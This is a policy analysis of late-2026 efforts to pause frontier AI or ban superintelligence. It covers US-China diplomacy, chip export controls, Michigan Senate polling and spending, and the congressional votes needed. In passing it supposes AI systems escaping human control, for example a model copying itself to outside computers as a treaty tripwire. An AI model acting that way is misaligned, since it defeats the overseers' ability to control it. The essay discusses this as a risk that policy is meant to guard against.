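The year's diplomacy has been more modest than any of these proposals. Before Trump and Xi's talks in May, Sanders brought American and Chinese scientists to the Capitol to discuss the dangers of AI. Responsible Statecraft described him at the time as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposite view, saying the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard."

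On May 11, Sanders welcomed the news that the U.S. and Chinese governments planned to discuss AI risks that week. In his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he called for scientists to share technical information and develop "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior, for governments to ensure that models were safe, and for Trump and Xi to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence. The redlines would be a sensible place to start, since experts could work on them without either country giving anything up.

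The two governments also planned a dialogue on AI for September, when Xi was due in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece published before the visit, said Xi had recently shown interest in working together on AI governance, and it urged Trump to seek a strong agreement. Coxon's resignation and the companies' call for a slowdown then made the subject more urgent. By September 14, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose headline also said not to count the two men out.

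Sanders renewed his appeal the same day. In Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026), he said that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated to prevent nuclear war and that Trump and Xi "must do the same" to keep AI from acting independently of human control. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted the September dialogue to discuss the pacing of frontier AI. It argued that key groups might not engage with the idea until at least one of the governments treated it as a priority or a real possibility.

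Trump did not take up the idea of a treaty and, as The Star reported, rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline for AI incidents, according to Amodei. A hotline would be useful in a crisis like the Hugging Face breach, especially if agents from one country were attacking computers in the other, but it would not limit what anyone could train. Amodei was still describing a verifiable freeze in December as something to try for, so the talks have evidently not produced one.

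### Official and expert views in China

Chinese leaders have acknowledged the danger in general terms. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, says that AI should always remain under human control. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. El-Sayed could cite both statements as evidence that the United States and China share some fears.

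In the 2023 initiative, China also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. Chinese officials plainly had American export controls in mind. They would presumably prefer a treaty that treated the two countries as equals to one that looked like an American attempt to keep China behind. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. China might use such a body to gain allies among developing countries, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would put two countries in charge.

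Some prominent Chinese experts go further than their government. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, published a transcript of the Capitol event, which included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng agreed, when asked, that rapid, uncontrolled AI development poses a substantial threat to the human race. He referred to a statement on superintelligence that he and Xue had both supported, presumably the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. The questioner had mentioned Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, who has warned that AI poses "existential risks."

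Xue has led a national committee of experts on AI governance, so officials probably hear these views. But his support for a prohibition does not mean China has offered to accept one. Hinton and Bengio have been giving Washington a similar message for years, and American companies are still training new models. Chinese academics also have reason to be careful about contradicting their government in public, so the experts who came to the Capitol were unlikely to criticize China's AI program in much detail.

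### Why China might sign, and why it might refuse

The best argument for an agreement is that self-interest alone gives both countries a reason to join. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a Chinese one would threaten the Communist Party as surely as an American one. Party leaders have spent decades making sure that no company, army or movement inside China can challenge them, so they have an obvious reason not to build something that might. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the institute's treaty proposal, argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. The speaker also thought that racing ahead of China might provide only a couple of months to make AI safe.

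Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. For instance, the two governments could agree in advance to suspend a project if a model copied itself to outside computers, and to let inspectors confirm that the project had stopped. Such a pact would be much easier to negotiate than a permanent ban, but it would offer less protection because each country could keep advancing until it saw a warning sign, and some dangers might come without warning.

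*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, points out that rival states have cooperated on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. These examples are encouraging, but the ozone agreement had the advantage that chemical companies could develop substitutes for the substances that damaged the ozone layer, and consumers barely noticed the change. A country that gives up superintelligence has no substitute for it.

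China's history with arms control is less encouraging. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. China denounced the treaty as an attempt by the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, long after it had an arsenal. More recently it has refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear forces, arguing that its own are much smaller. China has tended to accept limits after catching up, and a freeze on AI now would leave it slightly behind.

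Whether China joins could depend mainly on how its leaders view that gap. They would have reason to reject a freeze if they expect to overtake the United States within a few years, and reason to accept one if they expect to fall further behind. Chris McGuire, the former official who compared the two countries' best chips, expected the American advantage to keep growing. If he is right, China would have good reason to stop the race soon, though its leaders may be more optimistic about Huawei than he is.

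China may also place less value on developing more advanced AI than American companies do. A government plan from August 2025 aims for more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030, and factories, hospitals and local governments could make much of that progress with existing models. A treaty that left existing AI alone would allow most of this work to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic would give up more, because their investors are paying for future models.

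Generals and spies in both countries would be harder to persuade. Frontier models can find software flaws that human experts have missed and, judging by the December 3 warning about encryption, may also help to break codes. An intelligence service that could read a rival's messages would be reluctant to give up the next model, and even more reluctant to trust its rival to do so. The INF Treaty was simpler because it covered medium-range missiles, which, unlike AI models, have no civilian uses such as designing medicines or running banks.

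Distrust has been growing in commerce too. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes a Chinese crackdown on access to American models and American efforts to keep government agencies and companies from using Chinese ones. The State Department has told embassies to warn other countries about Chinese models, and American officials have repeated companies' accusations that Chinese developers stole their technology. This distrust would make it hard for the two governments to let each other's inspectors into their data centers.

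Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat in the House, wrote in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* that slowing innovation would ensure that "China writes the rules for the next century." His office published the piece in February 2026, before the summer's breaches, in answer to Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centers. His point about China is a good argument against the United States slowing down alone, but it has little force against a treaty that would slow China as well. His claim that "no amount of regulation" will stop AI development would rule out a treaty, but the small number of companies able to make advanced chips is a reason to doubt it.

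### Whether chip controls help

American chip export controls could help a treaty because the United States could offer to ease them in return. China wants better chips than it can make, and it would still want them under a treaty that limited training, since hospitals and factories need chips to run existing models. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has proposed such an exchange. As Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* summarizes it, the United States would scrap its chip controls, and the two countries would work together to keep advanced AI away from rogue actors.

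Mallaby reached this view after a reporting trip to four Chinese cities. He found that Chinese firms were getting around the controls by renting computing power abroad, combining older chips, and quickly copying American advances. He thinks their models trail American ones by only months and that China may be ahead in industrial uses such as mining and rail maintenance. If he is right, the controls are losing value every year, and Washington would get more by trading them away now than later.

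But Mallaby's deal is quite different from the one El-Sayed's plan would need. Mallaby compares it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members promised not to build any. Under an AI version, the United States and China could both build superintelligence as long as they kept it from everyone else. El-Sayed would have to ask for more in return for the chips, because his plan would need China to stop too.

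The export controls also make an agreement harder in some ways. They support the Chinese government's belief that Washington wants to hold China back, and they encourage smuggling, which would make a count of China's chips unreliable. They have also pushed China to develop its own chip industry. If Huawei eventually supplies most of China's AI chips from domestic factories, the United States will have less to offer in negotiations and inspectors will have more factories to watch.

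The United States could reduce the risk of giving up its leverage too early by releasing chips gradually, and only to registered sites that inspectors could visit. If China expelled the inspectors, the shipments would stop. China would keep the chips it already had, so the first shipments would need to be small. This would also give Chinese companies a legal source of chips and reduce demand for smuggled ones.

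Senator Elissa Slotkin, El-Sayed's future colleague from Michigan, wants to pause frontier models and new data centers and stop selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Stopping chip sales could fit with a treaty if the United States cut them off first and offered to resume them under the treaty. A permanent cutoff would protect the American lead during a pause, but it would leave China with one less reason to sign.

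### Stopping before China does

Amodei would wait for a verifiable agreement before pausing. The Sanders–Casar bill, which El-Sayed builds on, would pause American development while the United States negotiated an agreement. Nuclear history supports parts of both positions. In June 1963, John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Eight weeks later, the United States signed a treaty with Britain and the Soviet Union. But an earlier, informal moratorium had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing and within two months set off the largest bomb in history.

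Kennedy's offer had a condition that the American pause in El-Sayed's plan lacks. A senator could write a similar condition into a pause, so that it lasted only while China, as far as American intelligence could tell, trained nothing above a stated size. If China raced ahead, it would then restart its strongest competitor. An unconditional pause would give China the benefit of American restraint without requiring anything in return, and China would have less reason to accept inspectors. But a conditional pause might end over a false alarm, and intelligence agencies would have to detect a training run from a distance, which is harder than detecting a nuclear explosion.

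Time may be the greatest difficulty. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate, including a Soviet walkout of more than a year. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. At the pace METR has measured, AI systems would be very different by the end of negotiations unless both countries stopped training while they talked.

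## What voters wanted and who paid to persuade them

El-Sayed's win doesn't show that voters supported pausing frontier AI or banning superintelligence, though he had called for both before the election. He published AI Under Control on October 13, three weeks before Election Day. *Michigan midterm voters cite costs, government spending, culture wars and Trump* (Newman, 2026) reports more than 2.5 million absentee and early ballots, over half of the final turnout, so some people had probably voted before the plan came out.

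### What Michigan voters cared about

The voters Newman and colleagues interviewed on Election Day talked about affordability, health care, racism and control of the Senate. Interviews at polling places are not a representative sample, but the surveys found similar concerns. *Michigan General Election 2026* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,093 likely voters in late October, found that 52 percent called the economy poor and 57 percent disapproved of Trump's performance.

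Michigan State University's *Michigan State of the State Survey 95 Topline Results* (2026) measures more directly what helped El-Sayed. Half of likely voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who backed Medicare for All, and a third said less likely. Trump's endorsement, which Rogers had, put off 52 percent and attracted 26 percent. A Democrat who ran on health care against Trump's candidate could have won in Michigan that year without help from the AI issue.

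Before the August primary, 55 percent of Michigan primary voters opposed building data centers in or near their community and 27 percent were in favor, according to Emerson College Polling's *Perry Johnson & John James Tied for GOP Nomination for Governor*. But 40 percent named the economy as the state's top issue. In November, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities in all the Senate battlegrounds opposed having a data center built in their community.

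El-Sayed had campaigned on data centers since January. *Michigan Senate primary puts data center politics to the test* (Cama, 2026) called the primary a crucial test of whether a crackdown on data centers could help a candidate in a close statewide race. El-Sayed won by one point, too small a margin to settle the question. Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* found a clearer pattern further down the ballot, where opponents of data centers won primaries for Congress, the state legislature and attorney general.

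None of these poll questions mentioned superintelligence or a pause on training. A voter who objects to a data center nearby might be happy for OpenAI to build it in Arizona instead.

### How much AI moved votes

National surveys on whether AI affected people's votes produced results ranging from 1 percent to 57 percent. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) compared several of these surveys, including one that OpenAI paid the polling firm TrueDot to conduct. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reported the result from Cygnal, a Republican firm.

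| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centers had "a lot" or "some" influence | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Those positions influenced the vote, as a share of everyone in this half, when a yes-or-no question came first | 33% |
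| TrueDot, whole sample | Data centers were the most important of 15 issues | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI was what drove the vote | 1% |

The TrueDot experiment is the most useful of these because the firm divided its sample at random. When it first let people say that data centers had not influenced them at all, the share who reported an influence fell by 24 points. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but the random split makes that comparison hard to manipulate. The NBC and AP results are closer than they look, because only 23 percent of NBC's respondents chose "crucial," about the same share as in the AP poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

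Asking about a long list of issues makes each one look more important than it is, because a respondent can call all of them major. In the NBC poll, 90 percent called government corruption major, 89 percent the cost of living, and 74 percent the war in Iran. Asking for a single top issue understates concern about the rest, because someone who cares a great deal about AI but slightly more about grocery prices is counted only under prices.

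Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election. Mills reports that the answers included AI companies and data centers, as well as health insurers and drug companies. This result probably reflects the public's view better than either extreme in the table. Few people based their vote on AI, but many would welcome tougher rules, so El-Sayed has some room to act, though he can't claim a mandate.

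### Electric bills, jobs and extinction

Opposition to data centers is recent. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found 44 percent of Americans in favor of building them and 42 percent against, according to Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By this August, NPR could cite a Gallup poll in which seven in ten were opposed. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, by Lundry's count. (Ballotpedia counted 40 of 41.)

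Lundry thinks these votes were mainly about the cost of living, since people can vote down a building but not grocery prices. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23 percent named higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water use. Many of those who named harms from AI must have been thinking of lost jobs or fake videos rather than a system that escapes human control.

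Opposition to data centers also rose with proximity in a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters. They split evenly, 40 to 40, on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. A pause on frontier AI is a national policy, so the local landslides almost certainly overstate support for one.

The local results contain one encouraging sign for El-Sayed. Blanket bans averaged 78 percent and moratoriums 74 percent, but procedural rules, such as requiring a public vote on big developments, averaged only 51 percent. If people think the same way about AI models, a pause or ban may be more popular than an inspection regime. They may not, though, because a training run is harder for most people to picture than a data center.

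Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser who worked on campaigns in Michigan, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control," but weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. Young union members in the state told him they feared for the careers they were just starting. El-Sayed's June platform, with its automation levy and wage insurance, addresses that fear more directly than his October platform.

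Polls about AI itself find widespread unease. The Mining Journal's *AP-NORC poll* (2026) covers an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and the vast majority wanted the government to prioritize keeping it under human control. El-Sayed could cite both findings, but so could McMorrow or Amodei, since people who think AI is moving too fast may want it slowed rather than stopped.

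An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos is the best recent measure of the fear behind the ban. WKJC's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share of Americans who saw a "high risk" of each of several outcomes.

| Outcome of AI's growth | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
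| People lose the ability to make their own decisions | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

Extinction came last, but a third of the country worried about it, which is a lot for such an extreme outcome. The share was 40 percent among Democrats, 34 percent among independents and 24 percent among Republicans. "High" is hard to interpret. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and people might disagree about whether that is high. More people would say yes if asked whether AI *could* end humanity, because those who think the chance is small could also agree.

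Support for specific policies depends on which options the pollster offers. Newsradio WOOD 1300's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 68 percent of Americans favored a formal review process for advanced models in a June poll associated with the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which advocates stronger safeguards. El-Sayed and those who would regulate AI without a halt both want reviews, so this result doesn't favor either side.

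Pollsters have also asked more directly about a pause and a ban, but the clearest examples predate this year's incidents. In April 2023, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, and 69 percent then supported one on "some kinds of AI development." The question mentioned the signatories but no opponents, which probably raised the figure. El-Sayed's open-ended freeze would also go much further than a six-month pause.

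In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 adults alongside its petition. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure includes people who would lift a prohibition once scientists had the proof, whereas El-Sayed would keep it forever. The institute was also campaigning for a prohibition, and respondents did not have to weigh one against slower medical research or a Chinese lead.

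### The money in the Michigan race

The Senate race had drawn more than $205 million by early October, and general-election spending favored Rogers, according to Schuster's *Trump PAC helps drive Michigan Senate race toward record spending* (2026). Semblen's *Michigan Senate 2026 ads* (2026) gives later totals from Federal Election Commission filings.

| | El-Sayed | Rogers |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by the campaign | $53.8 million | $23.0 million |
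| Outside spending in support | $31.3 million | $45.1 million |
| Outside spending against | $127.4 million | $44.6 million |

Outside groups spent about $172 million in ways that helped Rogers and $76 million in ways that helped El-Sayed, although some of the spending against El-Sayed may date from the primary. El-Sayed's campaign narrowed the gap by raising more than twice as much as Rogers's, and campaigns pay lower rates for television ads than outside groups do.

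Most of the spending that reporters traced came from groups with causes other than AI. SLF PAC, which is aligned with Senate Republican leaders, spent $41.4 million against El-Sayed, and one of its ads attacked him over police funding and the early release of people from jail. In the primary, groups backing Stevens had spent more than $50 million, including over $30 million from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), Fortune reported. A group linked to AIPAC then spent $12.7 million against El-Sayed in the general election, according to *AIPAC-Linked Super PAC Spends $12.7 Million Against El-Sayed* (Moore, 2026).

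The AI industry was spending heavily on politics nationally. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates of both parties, Mills reports. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These national figures don't show whether either group spent money for or against El-Sayed.

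AI executives can also put money into a race through groups that aren't focused on AI. In 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC. A super PAC like that can spend the money on ads about crime or taxes, which voters would have no reason to connect with AI.

Timing can hide donors as well. Moore writes that the pro-Rogers group reportedly began receiving AIPAC's contributions after the last pre-election deadline for naming donors, so they would not appear in filings until after the vote. An AI company could do the same. Finding out how much the industry spent in Michigan would require tracing the donors behind each committee, and even that would miss money that passed through nonprofits that don't have to name their donors.

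### Rogers's investments

In the October plan, which Avachat posted, El-Sayed also charged that his opponent, Rogers, had up to $2.6 million invested in companies that stood to gain from the boom in AI and data centers. He cited The Lever, an investigative news site.

Senate candidates report the value of each asset as a range, such as $100,001 to $250,000, so an "up to" figure presumably adds the tops of the ranges. The true total could be less than half as much. The category is also broad. Companies that benefit from AI include utilities and makers of cooling equipment as well as chip designers and cloud companies, and many Americans own shares in all of them through retirement funds.

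The shares would still have given Rogers a personal stake in the decision, because a pause could lower their value. Voters have good reason to want to know about them. But the stake is weak evidence that the shares shaped his views, which matched Trump's and would probably have been the same without them. El-Sayed wants to bar officials of his proposed AI agency from profiting from the companies they regulate, and the same reasoning would apply to senators who vote on a pause.

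### El-Sayed beside other Democrats

El-Sayed won by a smaller margin than Jocelyn Benson, the Democratic candidate for governor, so his call for a pause may not have helped him much. *How Abdul El-Sayed, Jocelyn Benson won Michigan* (Mencarini, 2026) reports that Benson beat John James by more than ten points and carried 18 counties, while El-Sayed beat Rogers by seven points and carried 14. The difference is small, and would require only about 1.5 percent of voters, or some 70,000 people, to have chosen both Benson and Rogers.

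El-Sayed's call for a pause probably didn't cause the gap either, because the gap existed before he made it. In August, a poll by AARP (2026), the organization for older Americans, had Benson ahead by five points and El-Sayed by one. Voters over 50 who split their tickets preferred Benson by 28 points and Rogers by 33. Another August poll, GBAO's *Michigan Survey Results* (2026), published by the Democratic group Senate Majority PAC, had El-Sayed ahead by six, close to his final margin. Polls are too imprecise to rule out an effect of a point or two in either direction.

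The gap has more obvious explanations. In Michigan State's survey, 38 percent of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a Muslim candidate, though many of them may never vote for Democrats anyway. *Most Jewish voters backed El-Sayed, but many Michigan Democrats crossed party lines* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports on a survey of Jewish early voters, which found that many Democrats among them had crossed over to Rogers, largely because of Israel and antisemitism. Benson also faced a different opponent.

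El-Sayed and Benson both ran in a very good year for Democrats. All 83 Michigan counties shifted toward the party compared with 2024. Melinn (2026), in *Blue-Nami ‘26*, attributed the party's historic gains in the state to a drop in ticket-splitting. When more people vote for one party all the way down the ballot, a candidate's views on AI or any other issue make less difference.

Results in other states are even harder to interpret. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio by about five points after running ads that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio," and Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after promising to halt approvals of new data centers, Lundry reports. A Democrat who took a hard line on data centers also won the governorship in Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But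 Greg Abbott, whom Hinojosa beat, had also grown more skeptical of data centers before the election, as had Josh Shapiro, who won another term in Pennsylvania.

These candidates wanted to restrict buildings, so their victories are little evidence of whether voters want a halt to frontier AI. Sanders said in September that candidates had "got to start talking about" superintelligence now (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*), but neither he nor Slotkin, who also wants a pause, was on the ballot. Even if many candidates who supported a pause won, that would not show that the pause won them votes, because they would differ from the losers in their opponents, their money and the politics of their states. A survey could test this better by describing the same candidate to two random halves of a sample and mentioning the pause to only one of them.

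## What Congress could pass

Democrats, the party more open to a pause, won both chambers of Congress. When the new Congress begins in January, they will hold 56 Senate seats, including those of Sanders and another independent who sides with them, and Republicans will hold 44 (Associated Press, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). In the House, Democrats have won 260 seats and Republicans 173 (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026). Louisiana will fill the last two seats in runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

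### The votes a pause would need

A bill needs a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate, the number required to end debate (cloture). The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. The president negotiates treaties, which need approval from two-thirds of the senators present but no vote in the House.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
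|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 of 435 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 30, or 28 if Democrats win both Louisiana seats |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |
| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |

The figures for overrides and treaties assume that everyone votes.

Democrats could pass a pause in the House without any Republicans, even if 42 of their own members voted no. The Senate is harder, because a pause would need four Republican votes even if all 56 Democrats supported it. In September, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map" on AI, even within their own parties. If eight Democratic senators opposed a pause, its supporters would need twelve Republicans.

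A veto would be the largest obstacle. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, on a defense bill that both parties considered essential. Overriding a veto of a pause would require more than one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators to break with their own party's president.

Senate Democrats could change the 60-vote rule by majority vote, but this would do little for a pause while Trump can veto it. It would matter more after January 2029 if a Democrat is president then. Budget bills can already pass with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but each provision has to affect federal spending or revenue more than incidentally. A ban on training models would almost certainly fail that test, but El-Sayed's automation levy and Sanders's tax on company stock might pass it. That gives parts of the June platform an easier route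 through the Senate than the October one, though Trump could veto a budget bill too.

A treaty would probably also need an ordinary law, because a treaty alone does not normally let prosecutors send Americans to prison. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that enforced it at home. Even if 67 senators voted for a treaty banning superintelligence, the House might still have to approve the criminal penalties.

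Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. That includes the Sanders–Casar bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and the Lieu–Moran kill switch bill. The Sanders–Casar bill will be set back little, since it did not have a number when its sponsors unveiled it on September 23, Roll Call reported. Reintroducing it would also let Sanders and Casar fix its definitions, and El-Sayed could be an original sponsor of the new version.

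### Who has backed a pause or a ban

Sanders wrote the bill, and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is its lead sponsor in the House. When they announced it, Axios reported that it was unclear how much support they would get. Wu reported that progressives in Congress considered the ban a top priority for lawmakers and potential Democratic presidential candidates, but that does not commit them to signing the bill.

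Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, made one of the firmest commitments after the election, writing on November 4 that the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1" should include a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* (Tom's Hardware). Other Democrats want to pause only the construction of data centers. Ocasio-Cortez joined Sanders on a bill to do that, according to *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (Washington Examiner). Summer Lee of Pennsylvania called for a similar pause in October (Deto, 2026, *Summer Lee wants a pause on new data centers*).

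| Member of the new Congress | What they want to stop | How they have backed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Frontier AI for a time, superintelligence permanently | Sponsor of the Sanders–Casar bill |
| Greg Casar | The same | Sponsor of the Sanders–Casar bill |
| Abdul El-Sayed | The same, and recursive self-improvement | Campaign platform and statements |
| Yassamin Ansari | Advanced AI for a time, superintelligence permanently | Statement |
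| Elissa Slotkin | Advanced AI, new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China | Interview |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | New data centers | Sponsor of a separate bill |
| Summer Lee | New data centers | Statement |

Many more Democrats support international rules that stop short of a pause. Maria Cantwell of Washington and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Representative Ro Khanna of California asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards," Roll Call reported. El-Sayed could try to persuade these members, since enforcing a pause would require inspections. He can't count them as supporters of a pause, because governments could also inspect companies that are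 still training new models.

Some groups that worry about superintelligence also have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach." Senators who hesitate about the ban can therefore cite safety advocates as well as the industry.

### Slotkin's pause and her joint committee

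Slotkin is probably the most valuable supporter a pause has gained since the election. She is a former CIA analyst with a moderate reputation, and she won her Senate seat in 2024 by beating Mike Rogers, who ran against El-Sayed in 2026. On December 6 she called for the first time for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models. She also wanted to stop construction of new data centers and end sales of powerful chips to China, Popli reported. She presented these steps as a matter of national security.

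She also proposed an AI safety committee with members from both parties and both chambers. In a Substack post the next day, Slotkin (2026) called this "the first step in providing real guardrails" and said it should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight." Only the full House and Senate can pass laws, so she presumably means the committee could write bills and send them to both chambers for a vote.

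Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, a year after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and neither party could hold more than five of either chamber's nine seats. Most joint committees only study a subject, but this one could send bills to the floor, and it handled nearly all legislation on nuclear energy. The law that created the committee also required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear program, to keep it "fully and currently informed," including about secret work.

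A similar committee would suit AI in some ways. Export controls, cybersecurity, weapons and consumer protection now belong to different committees, so no single group of lawmakers sees the whole problem. Members of a joint committee could hire technical staff, learn the subject over several years and examine evidence that companies won't publish. The committee could, for instance, ask for the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment and read it in closed session.

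Members of the atomic committee became champions of the nuclear industry, and critics complained that they promoted reactors more eagerly than they questioned reactor safety. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. Members of an AI committee could come to identify with AI companies in the same way, especially if the companies briefed them and donated to them for years. Limiting how long members can serve on the committee would help.

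Existing committee chairs might object to losing control of AI bills, but Slotkin's committee has a large advantage over her pause because Trump could not veto it. Congress can create a joint committee through a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign. Opponents could still filibuster it in the Senate, so she would need at least four Republicans. If the Senate refused, the House could set up its own committee by majority vote, as it did in 2023 for competition with China.

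Slotkin and El-Sayed, who will represent the same state from January, both want to pause frontier AI and the construction of data centers. Slotkin also wants to halt chip sales, whereas El-Sayed's June platform would require sellers to know who their buyers are. El-Sayed goes further than her three halts by calling for permanent bans on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Their proposals also start in different branches of government. El-Sayed wants an agency that can inspect laboratories and block releases, which no congressional committee can do, but Trump would appoint its head. If the agency had to keep a joint committee informed, Congress could notice if the agency stopped enforcing the law, so the two proposals would work better together than separately.

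The halt to chip sales is the part of Slotkin's plan most likely to attract Republicans. Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, opposed the Trump administration's decision to allow sales of advanced chips to China. His bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would have Congress review the export licenses, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*. In June he said the United States could "stay ahead in this race" by keeping its chips from China, according to an account posted by Sen. Banks's office (2026).

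Sen. Elissa Slotkin has held a similar view for some time. In *Slotkin, Colleagues, Voice Opposition to President Trump's Authorization to Sell NVIDIA H200*, from her office, she and seven other Democratic senators called the decision "a colossal economic and national security failure." But Mast wants to stop the sales so that America can win the AI race, while Slotkin would combine stopping them with a pause in the race. A bill that only stopped the sales might well pass the Senate, but adding a pause would probably lose most of its Republican supporters. Slotkin's explanation for acting now, that Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," also won't help her recruit them.

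### Party leaders, committee chairs and the White House

Before the election, Congress showed much more alarm about AI than willingness to act. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). After the warnings of early September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

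By late September, Congress could plausibly pass only one measure before the election, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). NPR's correspondent had been slightly more hopeful. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found a broader willingness to regulate AI development but no quick path to a law.

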